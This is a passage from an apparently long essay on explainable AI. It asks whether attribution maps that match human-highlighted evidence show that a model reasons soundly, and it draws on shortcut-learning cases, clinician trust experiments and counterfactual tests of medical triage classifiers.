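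Leave-one-out matched the expected words best on both tasks, but deleting its top words lowered the probability least. Its lead in overlap on e-SNLI was small, and the audit included explanations for only 60 e-SNLI pairs, so the ranking of the three methods on that task is uncertain. It did best on one test of faithfulness, the e-SNLI insertion curve. But a hospital that chose its attribution method for triage by overlap would have chosen leave-one-out, which was the least faithful of the three on every triage measure.

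There is some evidence that overlap with human-highlighted words tracks accuracy. Among the six models whose triage attributions Delaunay examined, the most accurate, Nimble-9B, had the highest overlap (0.58), and the least accurate, Laya-421M, had the lowest (0.40). The scores in between were too close to be a very useful guide to accuracy. Tev1-0.8B had an overlap of 0.48 and answered the three-way triage question with 62% accuracy, while Clef-Flash-9B had an overlap of 0.51 and 97% accuracy.

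### Training a model to highlight the right pixels

If overlap with human-highlighted words showed that a model uses the right evidence in the right way, then training a model to increase that overlap should also reduce its reliance on shortcuts. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons? Evaluating Plausibility and Behavioral Change in Explanation-Guided Learning*.

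They pasted small pictures of clothing onto unrelated photographs and trained networks to name the garment, with ten kinds to choose from. The exact outline of the garment served as the human rationale. They then added one of three shortcuts:

- a coloured square in the top left corner
- a background photograph of a particular type, such as one kind of animal or vehicle
- a colour tint over the whole picture

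The shortcut matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures. Dembinsky and colleagues used one test set in which it matched as often as in training, and another in which they assigned it at random, so it did not help identify the garment. As the match in training became stronger, ordinary networks did better on the first test set and worse on the second, which confirmed that they were using the shortcuts.

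Guided training adds a second goal to the usual one of giving the right answer:

total loss = classification loss + λ × guidance loss

Training tries to make the loss as small as possible, and λ sets how much the guidance counts. The study compared four kinds of guidance:

| Guidance | What it rewards | How it uses the outline |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Naming the garment when the rest of the picture is blank | To alter the training pictures |
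| Uncertainty | Giving every answer the same probability when the garment is hidden | To alter the training pictures |
| Invariance | Keeping the attribution from falling outside the garment | To constrain the attribution |
| Alignment | Making the attribution map resemble the outline | To constrain the attribution |

Dembinsky and colleagues measured overlap as the share of a picture's total absolute attribution that fell inside the outline. On average, constraining the attribution raised this share by up to 14 percentage points but raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Altering the training pictures increased overlap less but improved average accuracy by up to 4.8 points, mainly through sufficiency training.

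For each kind of guidance, these figures use the value of λ that gave the best accuracy with random shortcuts. They are therefore favorable to all four methods, including the two that constrained the attribution.

The researchers also tested directly what the networks relied on. They measured accuracy on pictures with only the garment and subtracted accuracy on pictures with only the shortcut. Sufficiency training moved this difference towards the garment most reliably, especially for the coloured squares and for backgrounds that strongly matched the garment. In those cases, blanking out everything except the garment also removed the shortcut, so the network had to learn from the garment.

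The tint was harder to remove because it also covered the garment. This is the image equivalent of the doctor and actor example. A network can read the tint from the garment's own pixels, so it could rely entirely on the shortcut even when the attribution lies entirely inside the garment's outline. Sufficiency training brought weaker and less consistent gains for the tint.

The two attribution goals used plain gradients during training. Afterwards, overlap rose most consistently for gradients and closely related methods, and less consistently for LIME, SHAP and a method that covers patches of the picture. These uneven gains suggest that the networks had partly learned to produce better-looking gradients, since one might expect overlap to rise for all the methods if the networks had simply switched to using the garment. Dembinsky and colleagues relate this result to Goodhart's law, the observation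 that a measure becomes less informative once people optimise for it.

In one case with the coloured square, a network trained with all four kinds of guidance became more accurate with random shortcuts, relied more on the garment and highlighted the garment more. But its attributions became less faithful for every method the researchers tried. Their explanation is that the highlights had shifted towards the garment more than the network's behaviour had. The unguided network's highlights could be more faithful because they fell on the coloured square, which that network was using.

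The pictures were artificial, with a perfect outline for every garment, and real shortcuts are messier. But this simplicity favours overlap as a measure, because rationales collected in a hospital would be less exact.

### A study in which matching the marks did help

*VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), an earlier study, points partly the other way. It trained models to answer questions about pictures, such as what colour an object is. Its method combined the four kinds of guidance that Dembinsky and colleagues later tested, several of which built on earlier work. Its shifted test set changed how questions were distributed, so a model that had memorised the usual answer to questions with a familiar opening would do badly.

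The table gives the main results on computer-generated scenes. Overlap here is the rank correlation between the model's scores for the objects and the human scores, where 1 means that both rank the objects in the same order.

| Training | Accuracy on shifted questions | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 36.8% | 0.29 |
| With alignment | 41.6% | 0.37 |
| With sufficiency | 40.9% | 0.16 |
| With all four kinds of guidance | 43.8% | 0.23 |

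Alignment alone improved accuracy by 4.8 points, more than any other single kind of guidance. The full method's benefit seems to have come from the human marks, since its accuracy fell to 33.3% when the researchers replaced them with random ones. So training a model to match human marks can change how it behaves on unfamiliar data.

These results may differ from the clothing study's because the inputs differed. These models received a list of detected objects instead of raw pixels, and their shortcuts were mostly in the wording of the questions. Attention to the right object would directly counter guessing from the question, but it does little when the shortcut is a tint on the object itself. Neither study tested this explanation.

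Even here, overlap was a poor guide to which model was more accurate. The most accurate model had lower overlap than the one trained on answers alone, and sufficiency training raised accuracy while nearly halving overlap. Across the models trained on these scenes, the correlation between accuracy and average overlap was only 0.14.

Ying and colleagues found a much stronger relationship between overlap and accuracy when they looked at individual answers and took faithfulness into account. They sorted about four million predictions into three groups by how well their attributions did on deletion tests. In the most faithful group, answers with the highest overlap were right about 90% of the time, and those with the lowest overlap about 12.5%. In the least faithful group, overlap had almost no relationship with accuracy.

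This supports using overlap to judge single answers, provided that someone has tested the attributions first. The finding is a correlation, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge, and easy questions could produce part of it by making both the answer and the relevant object obvious. It is also little help in choosing between models for use on new data. Ying and colleagues tried several measures meant to detect correct reasoning for that purpose, such as accuracy when the model receives only the marked objects. That measure correlated at 0.33 with accuracy on the shifted questions, compared with 0.86 for ordinary accuracy on familiar ones. Adding all such measures to ordinary accuracy did not improve the prediction.

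### High overlap from a model that ignored the text

*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared human highlights with attributions for several language models, before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. Before fine-tuning, Mistral-7B, a small open model, was right on 31% of e-SNLI pairs, about the accuracy expected from guessing among three answers.

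At that stage, masking every word of both sentences never changed the model's answer, so its answers did not depend on the text. Its gradient-based highlights still had an F1 overlap of 46 out of 100 with the human marks, compared with 27 for random words.

Fine-tuning made the model much more accurate, and masking the highlighted words then changed half of its answers, but overlap rose only from 46 to 50. The overlap score was therefore almost the same for a model that ignored the sentences and one that depended on them.

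One weakness of the comparison is that Fayyaz and colleagues computed overlap from attributions for the correct label, but masked words to see whether the model's own answer changed. The gradients may have reflected a real effect on the correct label's probability that was too weak to change the answer. Even then, a user would have learned nothing from the highlights about why the model answered as it did.

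In other comparisons, overlap and accuracy did rise together. On a fact-checking task, their correlation over ten rounds of fine-tuning was between 0.70 and 0.97 for the three models tested, with attributions computed by multiplying gradients by the input. As with the triage models, improving a model can bring its attributions closer to the words people highlighted. But it doesn't follow that a model with a given level of overlap is good.

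Brandl and Eberle found large differences in overlap with human-highlighted words, but no matching difference in faithfulness. They asked four language models to classify film reviews and then list the words behind each correct answer. For three of the models, the lists agreed moderately with human marks on English reviews (kappa 0.53 to 0.60). They also ran layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes the output score back through the network to the input. Its top words had almost no agreement with the human marks on most of the reviews (kappa near zero).

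Masking each set of words had similar effects overall on the models' probabilities, and neither kind of explanation was consistently more faithful. This is partly because the attributions often gave their highest scores to the instructions in the prompt, such as the question. People had marked only words in the review, so the instructions could never match their marks. This mismatch reflects the limits of the marks more than a fault in the attributions, since the model may well have depended on the question.

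The two studies had different results on whether a model's own list or an attribution comes closer to the words people highlighted. Fayyaz and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, attributions usually came closer than the model's own list, and that they were also more faithful. The studies used different models, tasks and attribution methods, so neither result settles the question in general.

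### When overlap is useful

The best defense of overlap is that these failures arose because some of the attributions were unfaithful and some of the human marks recorded where people looked instead of what makes the answer correct. Dembinsky and colleagues accept that training on attributions can work if the rationale reflects the real causes. They cite a study by Talies and colleagues on finding the tips of cracks in materials, which took its target from the physical stress around the crack instead of from human highlighting.

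The reply is right about a large class of shortcuts. If a tested attribution gives nearly all the credit for an answer to words that describe real signs of stroke, then the registration desk's code, the ambulance and the reading glasses had little to do with that answer. If the same result held across many notes, including ones that the classifier got wrong, the hospital would have good reason to doubt that the classifier relies on such cues in similar notes. Low overlap would also be useful, because it would give the hospital a reason to find out how the other words affected the answer.

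Agreement with human-highlighted words is weaker evidence if the developer trained the model to match those words, or chose the attribution method because it matched them. Choosing a method this way seems to be common. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* cites a study of 25 machine-learning practitioners in which 32% chose a method by how plausible its explanations were.

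A model can still take a shortcut using only the words that people marked. In the doctor and actor example, the attribution is faithful and the marked words determine who paid whom, but the word-overlap model ignores their order. The "droop means immediate" classifier has a similar fault. Better marks cannot fix either model, because each already uses the right words but applies the wrong rule to them. To find the error, someone has to change the meaning of the text while keeping those words.

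## Whether people can detect a faulty model from its attributions

People need some idea of what might be wrong with a model's rule before they test it by editing a text. The best argument for using attributions is that they have often supplied that idea. Researchers have used them to catch models that did well on ordinary accuracy tests but relied on watermarks, backgrounds or marks on X-rays.

Those successes came from specialists who were examining a model. Nurses and doctors see highlights while deciding about a patient. The highlights may make them trust the model more, or may help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Many experiments measure only the change in trust.

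### Faults that attributions exposed

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers on a public collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of the picture. They scored almost equally well at finding horses, with 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older classifier.

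Heat maps showed a difference that the scores had not shown. The network's highlights fell on the horse and rider, while the older classifier's fell mostly on the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright watermark along the bottom edge, often in that corner. The people who built the collection had missed these watermarks.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures and confirmed the fault that the heat map had suggested. When they removed the watermark from a horse photograph, the older classifier no longer detected a horse, but the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older classifier classified it as a horse.

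The COVID-19 networks that relied on laterality markers are a medical example. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) also noticed highlights around the patients' shoulders, which sat higher in positive images than in negative ones. When they moved the shoulder region of a negative image up to the top corners, the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 6.57. Only about four of 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size had a larger effect.

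The shoulder cue is a strong point in favour of attributions because accuracy tests could have missed it. The difference in positioning also existed in the second set of X-rays, which DeGrave and colleagues used for outside testing, so a network could use it there and still look accurate. Oh and Jin used a similar positioning example to argue that some shortcuts survive testing at new hospitals.

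### Why sensible highlights are weak reassurance

A sound horse detector would rarely highlight a watermark, so a highlight there is a strong reason to investigate. A highlight on the horse is much weaker evidence that the detector is sound, because many faulty detectors would produce it too. In the earlier example with invented rates, a plausible attribution only slightly raised the probability that a triage classifier was sound, while an implausible one halved it.

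The deep network in the horse study also had a fault. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating their edge pixels. In aeroplane photographs this padding was usually plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected heat maps for all 20 kinds of object without noticing this. They found the problem only when a program grouped maps with similar patterns, and they confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

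A misleading cue can also be in the part of the picture an expert would want the model to use. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network to recognise which hospital system had taken a chest X-ray. The network was right for more than 99.9% of the images from two of the three systems. Its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but other parts of the image also contained clues. When the researchers divided images from one system into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the system with at least 95% certainty.

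Knowing which hospital an X-ray came from would help a pneumonia detector a great deal. In the data, 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A detector trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

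Zech and colleagues tested the effect of this cue by changing the training data. When both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the detector scored 0.739 on their images and 0.732 on Indiana's. When they set the rates at 9.9% for Mount Sinai and 0.1% for the NIH, its score rose to 0.899 on the hospitals' own images but fell to 0.641 on Indiana's. The heat maps came from the network that identified hospitals. They show that a detector could have identified the hospital from pixels over the lungs, where highlights would not have seemed odd to a radiologist, but they do not show which pixels the pneumonia detector used.

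A model can give a wrong answer even when its heat map correctly shows that it used a sensible part of the image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from the NIH and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured how strongly each heat map was concentrated on the chest, where 1 means the highlights are spread evenly over the image. For one network, a DenseNet, the typical value was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, both for correctly reported diseases and for false alarms.

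The next table shows how well two signals separated that network's correct reports from its false alarms, measured by AUROC. The margin, a measure of confidence, is how far the network's score was above its threshold for reporting a disease.

| Test site | Concentration on the chest | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

In Hanoi, 56.6% of the network's reports were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the largest margins reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting reports by their maps slightly raised the false-alarm rate.

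Chapagai and colleagues did not show the maps to radiologists, who might have noticed problems that this measure does not capture. For example, a map focused on the wrong lung would still count as concentrated on the chest. The study also concerns individual mistakes, which even a sound model makes, so it does not show how well maps reveal a shortcut.

### Looking for a cue that nobody has mentioned

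The researchers in the horse and COVID-19 studies were looking for faults and knew how to test their suspicions. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would also help someone who did not know what to look for. They trained models to estimate age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and name dog breeds, and planted a cue in one class of training images. The cue was a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images changed its answer to the class that carried it in training more than 85% of the time.

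When an image contained the tag, the maps from faulty models usually highlighted it. Their similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag ranged from 0.47 to 0.88, depending on the method and task, with 1 meaning identical. As a rule of thumb, the researchers considered 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 high. None of the four attribution methods reliably showed when a model relied on the blurred background, even to someone who knew that it did.

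Someone who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from faulty and normal models on those images. For guided backpropagation the similarity was 0.64 to 0.75, so the maps looked much alike. For the other three methods it was 0.32 to 0.42, so the maps differed. But an engineer with only the faulty model would have no normal maps for comparison, and the researchers concluded that none of the methods would reveal the unknown cue.

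The same problem could affect a hospital that inspects a small sample of notes. If a misleading code appears in 2% of notes, a nurse who reads 20 chosen at random has about a 67% chance of seeing none that contain it. Even a perfectly faithful attribution can't highlight the code in notes that don't contain it.

The maps also raised false alarms. They partly highlighted the tag even when the researchers gave tagged images to normal models, which did not rely on it. These maps' similarity to the ideal map for a faulty model was between 0.41 and 0.81. A highlight on an absurd cue is therefore a reason to test the model before rejecting it, since the model may be good.

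Adebayo and colleagues then ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one of two groups about possible misleading cues.

Participants saw either the model's predictions alone or the predictions with one of three kinds of explanation. The first was SmoothGrad, an attribution method that averages the maps from several noisy copies of an image. The second was TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chose in advance, such as the tag. The third showed the training images that most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

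| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who knew nothing about the cues gave both models a 4 without explanations, but with SmoothGrad they gave the faulty one a 3. However, 3 is the middle of the scale, so the typical participant was undecided about a model they should have rejected. Only participants who knew about the cues and saw TCAV results leaned towards rejection. TCAV had an advantage here because someone had to name the suspected cue before running it.

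All the tests used images. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether the results apply to text, where a strange word may be easier to notice than a blurred background.

### Choosing between two models with placebo explanations

Highlights might influence people just because they look informative. To check for this, *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) included a placebo, a bar chart of random importance scores. Its 796 participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person made ten choices between two models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings. For each choice, they used a chart of each model's most important features.

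The researchers trained one model on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles, then tested both in New York. The Los Angeles model looked better on data from its own city but did worse in New York. Participants had to pick the model that would be more accurate in real use, much as a hospital must judge whether a classifier from elsewhere will work on its own patients.

The charts showed random scores, SHAP scores, or the weights of a ridge or lasso linear model. The dense version of the data had 19 numeric features, and the sparse version had eight more, most of them categorical.

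| Explanation | Correct choices, dense data | Correct choices, sparse data | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge weights | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso weights | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

Random scores contain no information about the models, yet people who saw them chose correctly 60.2% of the time on the sparse data. Dinu and colleagues suggest that these participants picked the model whose displayed error was smaller for the listing they were viewing. That strategy would have been right in six of the ten sparse examples and five of the ten dense ones, which closely matches the results.

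SHAP helped on the sparse data, where it beat the placebo by 9.3 percentage points, but people still chose the worse model about three times in ten. A study without the placebo might have compared SHAP's 69.5% accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing and reported an effect about twice as large. On the dense data, SHAP's advantage over the placebo was only 3.1 points.

The ridge and lasso charts were faithful by design because they showed the models' own weights. They still did no better overall than random scores, and ridge did considerably worse on the sparse data. Knowing how much weight a model gives to bedrooms and reviews doesn't help someone who can't judge which weights suit New York. But the participants were mostly novices, so an estate agent might have done better.

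### More trust can raise or lower accuracy

Experiments with clinicians often measure whether their final decisions are right. Their accuracy can rise just because they accept more of the model's answers, so this is not a direct test of whether explanations help them spot its mistakes.

Suppose a nurse checks 100 yes-or-no answers from a triage classifier. If the nurse rejects an answer, the opposite one becomes the decision. The nurse accepts 70% of the answers without highlights and 90% with them, but in both cases accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate.

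| Classifier | Highlights | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 80 of 100 | No | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 62% |
| Right on 80 of 100 | Yes | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 74% |
| Right on 40 of 100 | No | 28 of 40 | 42 of 60 | 46% |
| Right on 40 of 100 | Yes | 36 of 40 | 54 of 60 | 42% |

With the better classifier, highlights raise the nurse's accuracy by 12 points, even though they don't help the nurse spot mistakes and lead the nurse to accept more wrong answers. With the worse classifier, the same increase in trust lowers accuracy. Experimenters therefore have to include wrong answers and report separately how often people accept them.

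*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) cannot separate the two effects. Explanations improved participants' accuracy, but all the advice was correct, so accepting more of it could only help. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend that later studies include incorrect advice.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) included faulty models in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone. The clinicians diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure, using nine written cases with chest X-rays. The explanations were heat maps over the X-rays.

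The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians working without AI were right about 73% of the time. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps. Predictions from deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and heat maps did not help the clinicians regain the lost accuracy.

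One biased model predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was at least 80 years old. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, well away from the lungs, which should have been a warning. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Jabbour and colleagues set a harder task than the one in the horse study, because their clinicians had to diagnose a patient and audit a model at the same time, and couldn't edit the image and run the model again.

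People can also readily follow wrong suggestions. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment shows how large an effect explanations would have to counter, but not whether they would reduce or worsen it, because it compared right suggestions with wrong ones.

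### What later studies with clinicians found

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which 861 clinicians in total evaluated explanations. Almost half of the studies appeared in 2025. The table shows how many studies measured each outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
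|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Resisting wrong AI answers | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The newer studies broadly support the earlier ones. Explanations usually increase clinicians' trust, but there is little evidence that they help clinicians reject wrong answers. Few studies have tested this directly, and their results conflict. In one that deliberately included wrong AI answers, clinicians accepted 86% of them. In another, explanations made clinicians more confident in both right and wrong predictions.

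The 23 positive results for diagnostic decisions overstate the benefit of explanations, because some of the studies compared an AI and its explanations with no AI at all. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when SmoothGrad maps were added. The second increase was not statistically significant, so nearly all the benefit came from the predictions.

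Trust and accuracy also don't always change together. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy but had no significant effect on trust. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received live predictions with heat maps and did not change their diagnoses.

Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the studies as having a low risk of bias and about 60% as having a high risk, mostly because so few clinicians took part. The counts also give a survey of opinions the same weight as a controlled experiment, so they are a rough guide to how often explanations work.

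### When explanations did help

Some experiments that included wrong advice had better results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which researchers varied whether a system's recommendations were correct. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones than those who saw none. The hospital's argument depends on this kind of benefit, but a score that combines the two could improve even if clinicians accepted wrong advice more often.

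The two studies that Ud Din and colleagues counted as positive for resisting wrong answers both used systems designed to discourage automatic agreement. One added friction to the decision. The other presented contrasting explanations, which its designers called "judicial", that the clinician had to weigh against each other. By contrast, a list of highlighted words usually supports only the answer the model has already chosen.

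The type of explanation may matter too. Across the 51 studies, attribution methods more often improved clinicians' opinions of the AI than their decisions. In several studies, explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts had better results for both. In one of these, example-based explanations raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%, a small gain.

Knowing what to look for also helped. The participants who leaned towards rejecting the faulty dog-breed classifier knew that it might use a misleading cue and had an explanation that measured that cue by name. Nurses who knew that "R1" was only a registration code would have a similar advantage if some of the notes they checked contained it. The rule "droop means immediate" would be harder for them to catch, because its highlights fall on a real sign of stroke.

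## What evidence would support a claim of sound reasoning

Nurses are unlikely to catch the rule "droop means immediate" by reading highlights, so someone has to test the rule itself. Many people who use explanations never do this. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods. Of these, 44.1% had checked their explanations against expert knowledge, which tests plausibility. On a separate question about faithfulness, 23.5% had either not evaluated it or assumed it.

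A test supports a claim of sound reasoning only if an unsound model would probably fail it. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) applies this standard to whether language models can explain human decisions. Wang argues that researchers should state exactly what they claim to have explained, then find evidence that weaker alternatives could not also produce. For the hospital, the alternatives are crude rules that give the right answer on ordinary notes.

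### Changing the meaning or the words

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in one small respect. Changing "facial droop" to "no facial droop" keeps the important words but changes the meaning, so a sound triage classifier should stop answering "immediate". Changing "facial droop" to "one side of the face is sagging" preserves the meaning, so the answer should stay the same. A classifier that follows the rule "droop means immediate" would fail both tests, and testers can see this from its answers alone.

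*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) used negation to test methods for changing a single fact in a language model. In its example, the edits were meant to change the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited models completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but they also gave "English" a very high probability after "is not". The methods had apparently linked her name to the word "English" without changing what the models treated as true.

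Published tests of triage models often make changes that should not affect the answer. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) swapped the patient's gender and first name in 9,346 case descriptions without changing the symptoms, vital signs or medical history. It left out 22 cases, such as pregnancy complications, where the patient's sex matters medically. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes adding a single phrase to each case, for example that the patient has no insurance or needs an interpreter.

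Adding one phrase at a time cannot reveal a rule that applies only when two cues appear together. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a factorial experiment, which varies several factors in combination. The experiment used 60 case descriptions and varied factors such as race, sex and barriers to getting care.

*Persona Routing Associated With Fewer Safety and Monotonicity Violations* tested how a model's urgency rating changes with the severity of a patient's condition. It used eight pairs of cases in which one version of the patient was clearly sicker, for example because of shock or low blood oxygen. A model fails if it rates the sicker version as less urgent. Testers don't have to agree on the exact urgency level, but a model that gave every patient the same level would pass.

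Testers who try many cues will, by chance, find some that seem to matter. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* used a statistical test for paired results to compare male and female versions of the same patient, and set a stricter threshold because it tested several models and prompts.

Edits can also reveal why a model made a particular mistake. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated system that finds unexpected behaviour and edits the prompt to look for its cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B claimed that a line of computer code, randomNum(10, 2), returns whole numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. The code named its two inputs "max" and "min", which wrongly suggests the ends of a range. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with those names, but in only 1 of 30 when the system renamed them "a"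 and "b". The calculation was the same, so the names almost certainly caused the mistake.

Most results are less clear, because an edit may change several things at once, and some behaviour changes after any small rewording. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out such cases. As a control, a hospital can make neutral edits, such as replacing "arrived at 12:00" with "came in at noon", and count how many answers change.

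Deleting whole parts of an input tests whether a model uses all the evidence. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, conversations between triage nurses and patients. The first four turns covered the main complaint, and later turns added vital signs and medical history. Deleting the first four turns shifted the models' agreement with the correct urgency levels by 0.02 to 0.21, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Deleting later turns barely changed it. In a comparison on 50 conversations, the best model scored 0.295, while each of three clinicians scored at least 0.887.

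GPT-5.5 and Claude could pick out warning signs from the later turns when asked. A model's ability to list the right details is therefore poor evidence that it used them. The deletion result has a weakness, though, because average agreement can stay level if some answers become right and others become wrong.

### Test sets in which the shortcut stops working

Minimal pairs can show that a model follows a bad rule, but they don't show how often the rule would cause errors in ordinary use. Testers can measure that with a set of real inputs in which the suspected shortcut no longer predicts the answer. The HANS dataset tests for grammatical shortcuts in a similar way, but with constructed sentences.

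Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patient notes, half of them urgent. Of the 500 urgent patients, 450 came by ambulance, compared with 50 of the others. A classifier that looks only for the word "ambulance" is right on 90% of the notes. Testers then choose another 1,000 notes in which half the patients in each group came by ambulance. The same classifier is now right on only 50%, which is no better than chance.

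A sound classifier's accuracy should be similar on both sets, unless the new notes are harder. Urgent patients who walk in may have milder symptoms, so a small drop in accuracy would be ambiguous. Nurses could classify both sets without the model to show how much harder the new notes are.

A good result rules out heavy reliance only on the cue the testers balanced. The code "R1", for example, could still match the answer in every note. Testing on notes from another hospital would remove many local habits at once, including ones nobody had noticed. But a drop in accuracy there would not show which habit the classifier had relied on, and Oh and Jin's objection about cues that every hospital shares would still apply.

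### Predicting answers from an explanation

Delaunay's simulators measured simulatability, which is how well an explanation helps people or programs predict a model's answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a two-phase test in which people or language models predict the answers first without an explanation and then with one. The improvement in their predictions measures how much the explanation helped.

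Word scores alone did not help Delaunay's best simulator. In a test with reading questions, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found that naming the most important words changed prediction accuracy by about one point at most, while naming the most important sentences raised it by 10 to 17 points.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that describe a network's activations, the numbers it computes between the input and the output. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted whether an edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. An edit counted as effective if it changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it changed it by at most 15. None of the tools improved Claude's predictions more than reading the original exchange did. Their descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely the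 connection between them. For one tool, an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour appeared for only 0.6% of the effective edits.

A large improvement in people's ability to predict the model's answers would show that an explanation contains information about the model's behavior. It would not show that the model's reasoning is sound, because an accurate description of a bad rule also makes a model easy to predict. Nurses who learned that a classifier answers "immediate" whenever it reads "droop" could predict its answers perfectly, and they would also know enough to reject it.

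### Models with faithful attributions built in

Some developers make the explanation part of the model's calculation. Steerling-8B, which learned from masked text so that missing words would be familiar, also has a layer of more than 33,000 concepts with readable labels. Madsen and colleagues write its raw score for an output token y as

ℓ(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is the part that no concept accounts for. Suppose the score for "immediate" is 4.5, made up of 3.0 from a concept labelled "stroke", 1.0 from "ambulance transport" and a remainder of 0.5. The model computes its score by adding these numbers, so removing the stroke concept lowers the score by exactly 3.0. Researchers don't have to estimate the contribution from outside, and nobody can reasonably dispute its size.

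The formula does not describe how the model detects the stroke concept. If the concept becomes active whenever the note contains "droop", its contribution is exactly right, but the model still gets "no facial droop" wrong. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that the whole model is understandable. They also warn that a concept can carry information its label doesn't cover, as when "sports" also encodes gender. Because the remainder could account for most of the prediction, they require developers to report its size.

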